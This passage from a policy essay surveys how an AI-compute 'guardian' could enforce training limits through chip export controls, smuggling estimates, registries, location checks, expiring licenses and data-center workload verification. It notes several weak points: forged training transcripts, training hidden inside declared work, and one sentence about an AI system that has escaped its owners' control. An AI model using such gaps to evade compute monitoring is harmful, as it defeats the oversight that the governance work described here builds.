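A second ChinaTalk author worked backward from the compute that Chinese models seem to need and also got about 2.8 million. The close agreement may be partly luck, because the ranges are wide.

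Huawei's production shows the effect of the controls more directly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Memory is the main bottleneck. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips will use Chinese HBM, while 750,000 will use slower memory and the rest will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, its output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

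These numbers are encouraging for a country trying to stay ahead of China, but a guardian is concerned with the absolute amount of compute. If somebody could connect all of Huawei's 2026 output and run it at 40% utilization, it would take about 33 days to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest of the strict training limits in the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. In practice, the chips will go to many different customers, and Huawei's software would probably lower utilization. At 10% utilization, the run would still take only about four months.

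A single site could exceed the lower training limits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs entirely on Huawei chips, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. It has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, but at 40% utilization it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which the draft treaty bans training, in under nine hours.

### Renting chips abroad

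A company can use a chip without possessing it. Chinese developers rent computing power in data centers in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, and ChinaTalk estimates that this gives them more compute than any other source. A guardian that considers only where chips are shipped would find no violation, because the chips were legally sent to those data centers.

Chinese firms could apparently also buy chips abroad without having to outwit the controls, because officials had left a gap. Feith says that a restriction on selling to the firms' foreign subsidiaries had been folded into a broader rule, and that when Washington stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, the subsidiaries could buy Nvidia's best chips for about a year. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* covers the notice that later confirmed the subsidiaries needed a license.

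A US rule in force since November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from avoiding chip export controls by renting computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers already providing that much have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and makes it harder for unapproved chip designers to get their chips made.

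The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore corresponds to roughly 760 H100s in a data center or group of linked data centers. At 40% utilization, that many chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days and repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in a little over four months. The threshold may be low enough to keep Chinese companies from renting huge clusters, but is far too high for a guardian enforcing the draft treaty.

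It is too early to see the results. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Another developer, Z.AI, might have to delay its next large model until 2027. These predictions come from anonymous sources, and Chinese companies have an interest in how Washington judges its controls.

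If Moonshot is right, rented chips matter more for developing models than ChinaTalk thought. ChinaTalk considered distant data centers unsuitable for large training runs because of communication delays, although a reader objected that Chinese restrictions on exporting data were a bigger obstacle. Moonshot's prediction also shows roughly what denial can achieve, since losing a major source of compute would halve the company's pace but wouldn't stop it. In the simple race model, a rival improving at half the speed would take twice as long to catch a guardian that wasn't improving.

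### Why a chokepoint weakens with use

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why chokepoints are useful to governments. Global networks tend to develop a few central hubs, such as the SWIFT system for messages between banks. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and can cut other countries off. A government with authority over TSMC could likewise see who orders advanced chips and block those orders. But cutting off a customer undermines the guardian's ability to watch it, because the customer will look for another supplier and the guardian can no longer see its orders.

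*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, models how countries react to the threat of being cut off. A dominant country can demand concessions from another country worth up to what that country would lose if it were cut off. The other country can anticipate this and invest in alternatives beforehand, even worse and more expensive ones, to reduce what the dominant country can demand. Economies of scale make the alternatives unattractive at first, but they improve as more customers use them, which makes it easier for the next customer to switch.

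In their model, power rises steeply as the dominant country approaches complete control of an input. A common assumption in trade economics shows why. Suppose that buyers can substitute one supplier for another with a constant elasticity σ, where a higher number means easier substitution. If suppliers with a share s of the buyers' spending disappear, the effective cost of the input is multiplied by:

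(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

With σ = 3, losing suppliers with a 50% share raises the buyer's cost by a factor of 1.4, compared with 3.2 for a 90% share and 10 for a 99% share. A guardian whose share fell from 99% to 90% would still look dominant, but the extra cost it could impose on the buyer would fall by about three-quarters. The elasticity of 3 is only for illustration, and nobody knows the true value for AI chips.

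EUV machines are a strong chokepoint because there is still no alternative to ASML, while packaging is a weak one because capable alternatives already exist. HBM seems to be moving from a strong chokepoint toward a weak one as alternatives develop. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese manufacturers can supply to Huawei, but that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028.

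### Two readings of the record

Feith thinks the controls work. He cites Chinese AI executives' complaints about chip shortages, the effort that goes into smuggling, and above all the joint work by the United States and the Netherlands since 2019 to keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China. Epoch AI's figures mostly support his view. Nvidia's best chip in production is rated nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027.

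The other interpretation is that the controls have given China's chip industry the customers and the urgency it lacked. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, largely because official Nvidia sales had paused after the controls tightened. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. According to Epoch AI, this shift could reinforce itself, as Chinese developers forced to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, and Huawei's fixes make the chips more attractive to other developers.

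Chinese toolmakers are making progress too. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own advanced DUV machines. SMEE, the leading Chinese lithography company, claims that more than 90% of the key components in its main chipmaking machines are Chinese, according to *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (DIGITIMES, 2026). But the quantities are small. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares five Chinese lithography machines a year with ASML's 130.

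Feith replies that China wanted independence long before the controls and has come to dominate industries that never faced comparable ones, including solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail. This is a good argument against crediting the controls with all Chinese investment, but it also suggests that China will keep trying even if the controls end. Some announcements probably exaggerate its progress. One South Korean specialist quoted by Jo suspects that China publicizes prototypes to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless. Another says that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. Epoch AI reports that the developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed and went back to Nvidia.

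Both readings can be true, because the controls can reduce China's supply now while increasing its investment in future supply. The evidence for the first effect is stronger because it appears in current production, whereas nobody can observe how much China would have invested without the controls. Even so, the chokepoint looks temporary. If Epoch AI is right, it should keep China well behind until at least 2030. That might be long enough for a guardian that needed a delay of only a few years, but not for one with Goertzel's 200-year term.

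A complete halt to AI chip production might last longer than export controls if it also stopped the production of chipmaking tools and spare parts, because existing factories would gradually wear out. But it would also give every excluded country a very strong reason to build its own chip industry.

### The chips that already exist

Halting production does not affect chips already in use. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that the leading designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. Nvidia's expected production for 2026 alone would more than double that. Ten thousand H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, would be less than one four-thousandth of the combined stock.

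Waiting to halt production makes the problem worse because the stock of existing chips keeps growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the total stock is growing at the same rate, a guardian that halts production a year later will face 2.5 times as much existing compute. After a halt, the stock would slowly shrink as chips broke and nobody could replace them, but a rival would need the remaining chips to last only until it finished training.

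Most of these chips have well-known owners. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle hold over 70% of the world's AI compute. Many other owners hold the rest, and the guardian would need to locate those chips before a halt in production could limit what a rival can do.

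## Counting and tracking chips after they leave the factory

To work out how many chips are outside its control, a guardian can start with every chip the factories have made and subtract the ones it can account for:

unaccounted chips = produced − located − scrapped

The result includes chips in transit to customers and chips that owners have lost track of, so it is only an upper limit on hidden capacity. The number of scrapped chips also needs checking, since an owner could report a working chip as scrapped.

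### Why small errors matter

Nobody has counted the world's AI chips individually. Epoch AI estimates how many the leading designers have sold, then assigns them to owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and studies of large data centers. Of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Chinese customers and the five largest American owners together held a little over 15 million. Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of who owns the remaining nearly 5 million.

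Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes that chips start work about three months after they are sold. On that assumption, only about 16 million of the 20 million were running, and the other 4 million would have been in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished data centers.

The total has grown a lot since then, and it will reach about 50 million by the end of 2026 if it grows 2.5-fold in a year, as quarterly sales have. Adding up production gives a similar figure. Nvidia's expected output of 23 million would bring the total to 43 million, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped another 2 million in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI.

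A 1% error in the 2025 total is 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for twenty sites of 10,000 each. By the end of 2026, a 1% error would be enough for fifty such sites. Errors this large are easy to make even when nobody is trying to deceive the people counting. For example, in April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake in how it had subtracted Oracle's chips, which had inflated the world total by about a million, or 5%.

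A guardian could do better than this by getting serial numbers directly from the factories, since so few companies make advanced chips. Establishing how many of the chips have been located would be harder, because that depends on thousands of owners, some of whom may be lying.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Chip smuggling to China is the best evidence of how many chips can go missing. In one case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 chips unaccounted for have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has publicly established where they went, and Epoch AI says that possibly none of them reached China.

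The largest alleged case involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment states explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China, although Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half of the total did.

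Epoch AI found a dozen documented cases of alleged chip smuggling, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of that. The figure could be too high, because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have arrived. But it leaves out undiscovered cases, so Epoch AI is almost certain that the true number is higher.

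Epoch AI estimated the true number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on exports and the other on sales in China. For the first, it reduced the documented cases to allow for false or overstated allegations, then scaled them up for undetected ones, assuming that investigators and journalists discover about 25% of smuggling, with a 90% range of 10–80%. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporting suggested that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, and that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the sellers, and combined the two results by simulating thousands of possible values for each uncertain number.

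| Estimate of chips smuggled to China through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Sites of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented cases | 282,000 | none given | 28 |
| From exports | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million | 53 |
| From resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million | 70 |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 66 |

The combined median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and roughly a third of China's. It is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000, mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were recent models.

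The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but both depend heavily on guesses. Epoch AI based its 25% detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be easier or harder to detect than chip smuggling. For the same documented cases, a detection rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. A guardian would face the same difficulty, because it could not work out how much smuggling it had missed from the smuggling it found.

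Trade statistics provide a partial check, since each shipment should appear in both the exporting and the importing country's records. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the unit price in the Supermicro case. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. Countries can classify or value the same goods differently, and some of these servers may belong to cases already in the table.

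Searching public documents for individual chips turns up much less than the billions of dollars in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that traveled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

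### Fake equipment and insiders

Prosecutions in 2026 suggest that smugglers can get past inspections. In one American case, the Justice Department alleges that fake equipment misled an inspector. An inspector who only counts boxes cannot detect such fakes. A better method would be to send each chip a fresh random number and require a reply that only that chip could produce.

Even an inspection by the manufacturer may not prevent diversion. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was so large that Nvidia staff had to visit the site to confirm the installation, yet Epoch AI lists all 2,400 among the chips diverted to China.

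In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people with illegally selling 130 servers to Chinese customers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the accused include Supermicro employees and a senior Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors call the central figure. This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee for illegal exports. If the servers had the usual eight chips each, they held about 2,500 H100-equivalents. That is small compared with the Supermicro case, but at 40% utilization those chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for all training, in about 12 days. If the charges are true, a guardian that relied on Nvidia's staff to check customers would have been relying on a manager who was helping to smuggle the chips.

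### A registry of owners and transfers

A registry lists every chip's serial number, owner and address. The factory makes the first entry. Each time somebody sells or moves a chip, both parties report it, and inspectors visit to confirm that the chip is at the listed address.

No government has such a list for the whole world. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, said that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes that companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership. Malaysia has required permits and 30 days' notice for exports of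 advanced American AI chips since July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025).

Chips already in use have serial numbers, but someone would have to collect those numbers. Until then, the registry would omit the chips whose owners had a reason not to report them.

False entries would defeat a chip registry, especially if buyers and sellers collude, so its accuracy depends on inspections. Testing a random sample of chips detects large thefts more easily than small ones. If 100 of the 10,000 chips at a site are missing or fake, an inspector who tests 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 10 are missing, the inspector has to test about 2,600 for the same chance. A rival who took 10 chips from each of a thousand such sites would have 10,000 chips, while each site's records would still be 99.9%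 accurate.

### Checking location by signal delay

A chip's location can be checked remotely because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and sends the result back. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and measures how long the exchange took. Then:

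distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's signed reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km away. Southern China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply over fiber in less than 20 milliseconds. A cautious verifier would assume the speed of radio signals in air, about 300 km per millisecond, and conclude that the chip is within 600 km, which still rules out China. Slow networks can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location.

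*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that location verification could work through software alone and at fairly low cost. IAPS considers the method less precise than GPS but harder to fake. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could falsify its location. They expect that chips would need better protection against tampering, particularly if the opponent were a state.

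Existing chips can use the software version if their owners install it and keep the chips connected, which a smuggler has no reason to do. If a chip stops replying, the guardian knows something is wrong but not where the chip has gone, and it may simply have broken down. For this reason, *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, favors using signal-delay checks to find leads for physical inspections, though it warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. It also calls for one organization to keep the record of where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner.

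A guardian needs to locate chips more precisely than an export control agency does. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in. But a 20-mile radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometers, so a declared data center and a secret one across the city could look the same.

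Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location reveals little without context, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with links to China. The objection is fair if location checks are the only control, so a guardian would also have to monitor what the chip was doing.

### Licenses that expire

If chips needed licenses that expired, a missing chip would stop or slow down drastically when its license ran out, even if nobody found the chip. A licensing authority would sign each license, which would be valid for a fixed time or number of operations. Before renewing a license, the authority would check the chip's location and registry entry.

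A chip's license should expire before a thief could use stolen chips to exceed the compute limit. If licenses last 90 days and somebody steals 10,000 H100s just after renewal, the thief could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization before the licenses expired, thirty times the draft treaty's limit for all training. Keeping that many chips below the limit would require licenses that last less than three days. For a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, 90-day licenses would be short enough.

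With short-lived permits, a failure at the licensing authority could shut down much of the world's computing within days. The system would also depend on chips resisting tampering and on the authority keeping its signing key secure. Tampering with one chip would free only that chip from the permit requirement, unless the same method worked on others, but anyone who stole the key could issue permits for every chip.

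The chips in use today will keep running whether or not anyone renews a license. Scher and Thiergart describe hardware that might change this, a secure processor attached to an AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The guardian would need physical access to each chip, so it couldn't fit the hardware to chips it had already lost.

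### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require some of these tools. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

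The act has not yet passed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee now supports including chip measures in the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last the sponsors needed and that, as of December 4, the bill's text was due within days.

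In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman, who has no legal training, reviews the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. As Rehman quotes it, the bill gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Periodic audits at the customer's site would count as such a mechanism, so the chips might not have to report their location. Rehman objects that unless audits are random or at very short notice, the owner can move chips before the inspectors arrive. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the law passes, and a record of every exported chip's location and user would be optional.

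For a guardian, the act's scope is a bigger problem than its deadlines. It applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, but most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds, newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, must use its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software checks locations using signal delays and data from the servers, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Even if all of those were recent Nvidia models, 100,000 chips would be only about half a percent of the world's AI compute. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect.

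### What an AI with all the records could add

An AI guardian could do this work much better than the agencies that do it now. CNAS reported that BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, with about $55 million for enforcement. Smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes Reuters as reporting that US authorities have hidden tracking devices in chip shipments, but only in those they considered high-risk.

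A guardian that could see all customs, payment and shipping records could compare the exporting and importing countries' records of every shipment as it happened. Epoch AI, by contrast, published its analysis of the Malaysian trade months after the period it covered. The guardian could also compare purchases with the space and electricity each buyer had. US prosecutors say that the front company in the Supermicro case could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts, and a data center typically needs about twice the power of its chips, so the guardian would have reason to investigate a buyer with that many chips and only a 2-megawatt power supply. These checks involve too many records for people to do by hand, but they don't require superior intelligence.

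If these checks raised the share of smuggling that the guardian discovered from 25% to 95%, about 33,000 of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would escape notice instead of 495,000. That would still be enough for three sites of 10,000. Discovering smuggling also doesn't return the chips. Epoch AI points out that investigators who catch a repeat offender often learn about earlier shipments whose chips are already in use.

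Better analysis would also produce false alarms. If 500 of 100,000 transfers in a year were illegal, a guardian that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the legal ones would raise 475 correct alarms and 995 false ones. Inspectors would have to visit the sites to tell them apart. With too few inspectors, the guardian would flag many illegal transfers that it couldn't prove were illegal.

The guardian could not recover information that nobody recorded or that the people involved falsified from the start. An insider can make a false sale look normal in every database, and a government can alter its records or refuse to share them. Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so Chinese authorities have no smuggling law to enforce once the chips arrive. China also makes its own chips, and a guardian that underestimated Huawei's 2026 output by 10% would miss about 88,000 H100-equivalents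 even if nobody smuggled any.

Even perfect tracking of new chips would not account for those already lost. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A year later, these will make up little more than 1% of the world total, but those that still work will be able to do as much computing as before. The guardian would have to search for the buildings that house them.

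## Checking what known data centers are running

A guardian that has found a data center and counted its chips still doesn't know what they are computing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for a harmless purpose takes the same hardware as training one for a criminal purpose, and that only the code and data may differ. An inspector therefore couldn't tell them apart by looking at the machines. Even the data center's owner may not know, because it may be renting the chips to customers whose work it can't see. Spying could reveal some of the work, but Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, doubt that it could give one country reliable access to everything a rival's data centers compute.

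Shavit compares the problem to monitoring uranium enrichment. The same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check which they are making. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is. The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of FLOP used in training, but no instrument measures that directly.

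*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes first requiring owners to declare what their chips do. The guardian then has to check that the declared jobs are genuine and within the rules, and that the chips haven't done anything else. A rival will cheat wherever the checks are weakest, so the system is only about as good as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues aim to detect the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months, far more than the sixteen H100s at which the draft treaty's monitoring begins.

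### Checking declared work

A declaration lists each job's code, data and model, and the chips it used. With the declaration alone, the guardian can catch only careless lies, but it commits the owner to an account that the guardian can test. To protect trade secrets, the owner can start by handing over only a hash, a short string calculated from the data. If the owner later produces different data, its hash won't match the original.

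In Shavit's design, software built into each chip pauses it at random moments and records a hash of the model weights in its memory. The owner keeps a transcript of the training, including the code, the data in order, and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the matching transcripts. They rerun only a few short stretches of training, because rerunning everything would take as much compute as the original training. Each stretch runs from one saved copy to the next, and the inspectors check that they get nearly the same result.

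Testing the transcript of a run should catch an owner who describes a forbidden run as something else, but researchers have already found ways to forge transcripts that pass an earlier version of the test. Nobody has a version that is provably secure. Inspectors have one advantage, which is that the owner must commit to a transcript without knowing all the tests they will use. The IAEA similarly keeps some of its methods secret.

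Shavit estimates that it would take 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes a world stock equal to 30 million H100s. With a stock equal to 50 million and the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same formula gives 3.8 million inspections a year and about 3,800 inspectors.

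A world organization could afford that many people, but an inspection within 30 days could come weeks after 10,000 H100s had finished such a run. Shavit proposes looking for much smaller runs and inspecting continuously, which would require even more inspections.

### Looking for undeclared work

Electricity use shows whether chips are busy, but not how much arithmetic they are doing for the declared job. Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from less than 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and how well the software suits the hardware. The guardian therefore has to estimate how much chip time the declared work should have taken.

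Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and the guardian assumes 40% utilization. If the owner actually achieves 50%, the declared work needs only 8,000 chips, and the other 2,000 could do 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work in about 12 days. If the guardian instead assumes 50% and an honest owner manages only 40%, a fifth of the chip time will seem unaccounted for.

More detailed measurements can help identify the kind of work. Power measurements alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software using measurements of power, network traffic and chip activity has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But that was in cooperative settings, and nobody had systematically tested the method against owners trying to disguise their work. Researchers have since begun to study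 concealment. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of recordings of the current that chips draw, including some in which training was hidden within the declared work of running a model for users.

Network traffic is another source of evidence. A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, and stock exchanges already use taps to monitor their traffic. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes taps that send the guardian only hashes of the traffic, while the owner keeps the data. The guardian later picks some hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to a sealed group of computers inside the data center. The group includes computers from both sides, which rerun the job separately, and their results must match before any result leaves the group.

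Taps can expose undeclared data entering or leaving a group of chips, but not work that stays inside the group. As an optional fix, Cankaya proposes filling the machines' memory with random data, which leaves no room for anything hidden. Overwriting the fast memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and overwriting their disks would take hours.

Both sides would also need to trust the taps, since a tap could be a spying device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap for this purpose, but only as a schematic design. Cankaya wants a complete monitoring system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, that would be less than $30 million, and ideally less than $3 million. Nobody has built the system yet, so its actual cost is unknown.

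The guardian could also limit the links between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data constantly, while running a finished one requires much less communication. Chips locked into small groups, without fast links between the groups, would be impractical for large training runs. Baker and colleagues mention this as a way to set some chips aside for other uses, and Shavit suggests it for chips in education and small-scale research that would be exempt from monitoring. The guardian wouldn't need to understand the work being run, but the limit would also block harmless training and would work only as long as training needs fast links. Shavit leaves open how inspectors could later confirm the way an owner had connected the chips.

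Cameras are already standard in data centers, and they can show someone removing chips or interfering with a sensor. Inspectors can look for hidden rooms and unmetered power cables. Cameras and inspections don't reveal what the chips are computing, but the other checks depend on them, because a meter is useless if the owner can bypass it.

| Check | What it can catch | Main weakness | Does it exist? |
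|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Contradictions in the owner's account | The owner can lie | Could start immediately |
| Rerunning samples | False descriptions of a job | Forged records may pass | Tested only in research |
| Power measurement | Large amounts of unexplained work | Small jobs fit within the margin of error | Meters exist, but a reliable way to infer FLOP doesn't |
| Network taps | Undeclared data moving in or out | Work that stays among the chips | Ordinary taps exist, but not ones that rival states could both trust |
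| Limits on links | Large training runs of any kind | Blocks harmless training too | Proposed |
| Cameras and inspectors | Missing chips and tampering | Can't see the computation | Yes |

Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data center computations, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They think monitoring devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, while new features inside the chips would take years. Their schemes also need a neutral data center that rival states would build and guard together to test secret data without either side seeing it.

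### Deterring a cheat who has to stay hidden

The guardian doesn't have to catch every violation if potential cheats have enough to lose. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, who will cheat only if there is a good chance of going unnoticed. Such a rival is deterred if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose a company would gain $10 billion from forbidden work and lose $20 billion if the guardian caught it. A detection chance above 50% is then enough to deter the company. If 1% of its jobs are forbidden and rerunning a forbidden job always exposes it, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching the company, as in the search for missing chips. The expected penalty is 0.95 × $20 billion, or $19 billion, which exceeds the gain. If the company can make the same gain with only 0.1% of its jobs, 300 checks have just a 26% chance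 of catching it, and the expected penalty falls to $5.2 billion. The guardian then needs about 700 checks to deter the company.

The number of checks needed depends on the proportion of forbidden jobs rather than the size of the data center, so checking takes up a smaller share of a large site's computing power. Cankaya illustrates this with zero-knowledge proofs, a slow cryptographic method for proving that a job ran as claimed without revealing its contents. In a fleet of 200,000 chips running a fairly small model, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the guardian could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the jobs were forbidden.

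Deterrence is weakest against the kind of project that a guardian exists to stop. Someone who expects a superintelligence to bring control of the world may value that control at far more than the size of any penalty. If the gain is $1 trillion and the penalty is still $20 billion, even certain detection won't deter a rival who keeps the gain. Detection has to come early enough to take away the gain as well as trigger the penalty. Cheating then becomes a losing bet if the chance of detection is above about 98%.

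The condition also assumes that the rival fears being caught. A government about to leave the agreement may not care, and an AI system that has escaped its owners' control may have no money or reputation to lose.

### False alarms

A check can fail because of a random memory error or a fault in the checking software, so a failure doesn't prove that anyone cheated. If one honest job in 1,000 fails for these reasons, 300 checks a day will produce at least one failure on 26% of days. A company that cheats on one job in 1,000 would fail equally often, so the guardian couldn't tell cheating from error by counting failures.

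Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the guardian treated every technical fault as a violation. But if it routinely excused failures, cheats could pass off violations as faults. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to identify common innocent causes through testing beforehand and to agree on how an investigation would proceed. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting an explanation, then inspecting the suspicious site more intensively, and then giving inspectors access to more of the owner's confidential information. In extreme cases, the guardian could demand that the owner turn off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation.

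### Where the guardian needs judgment

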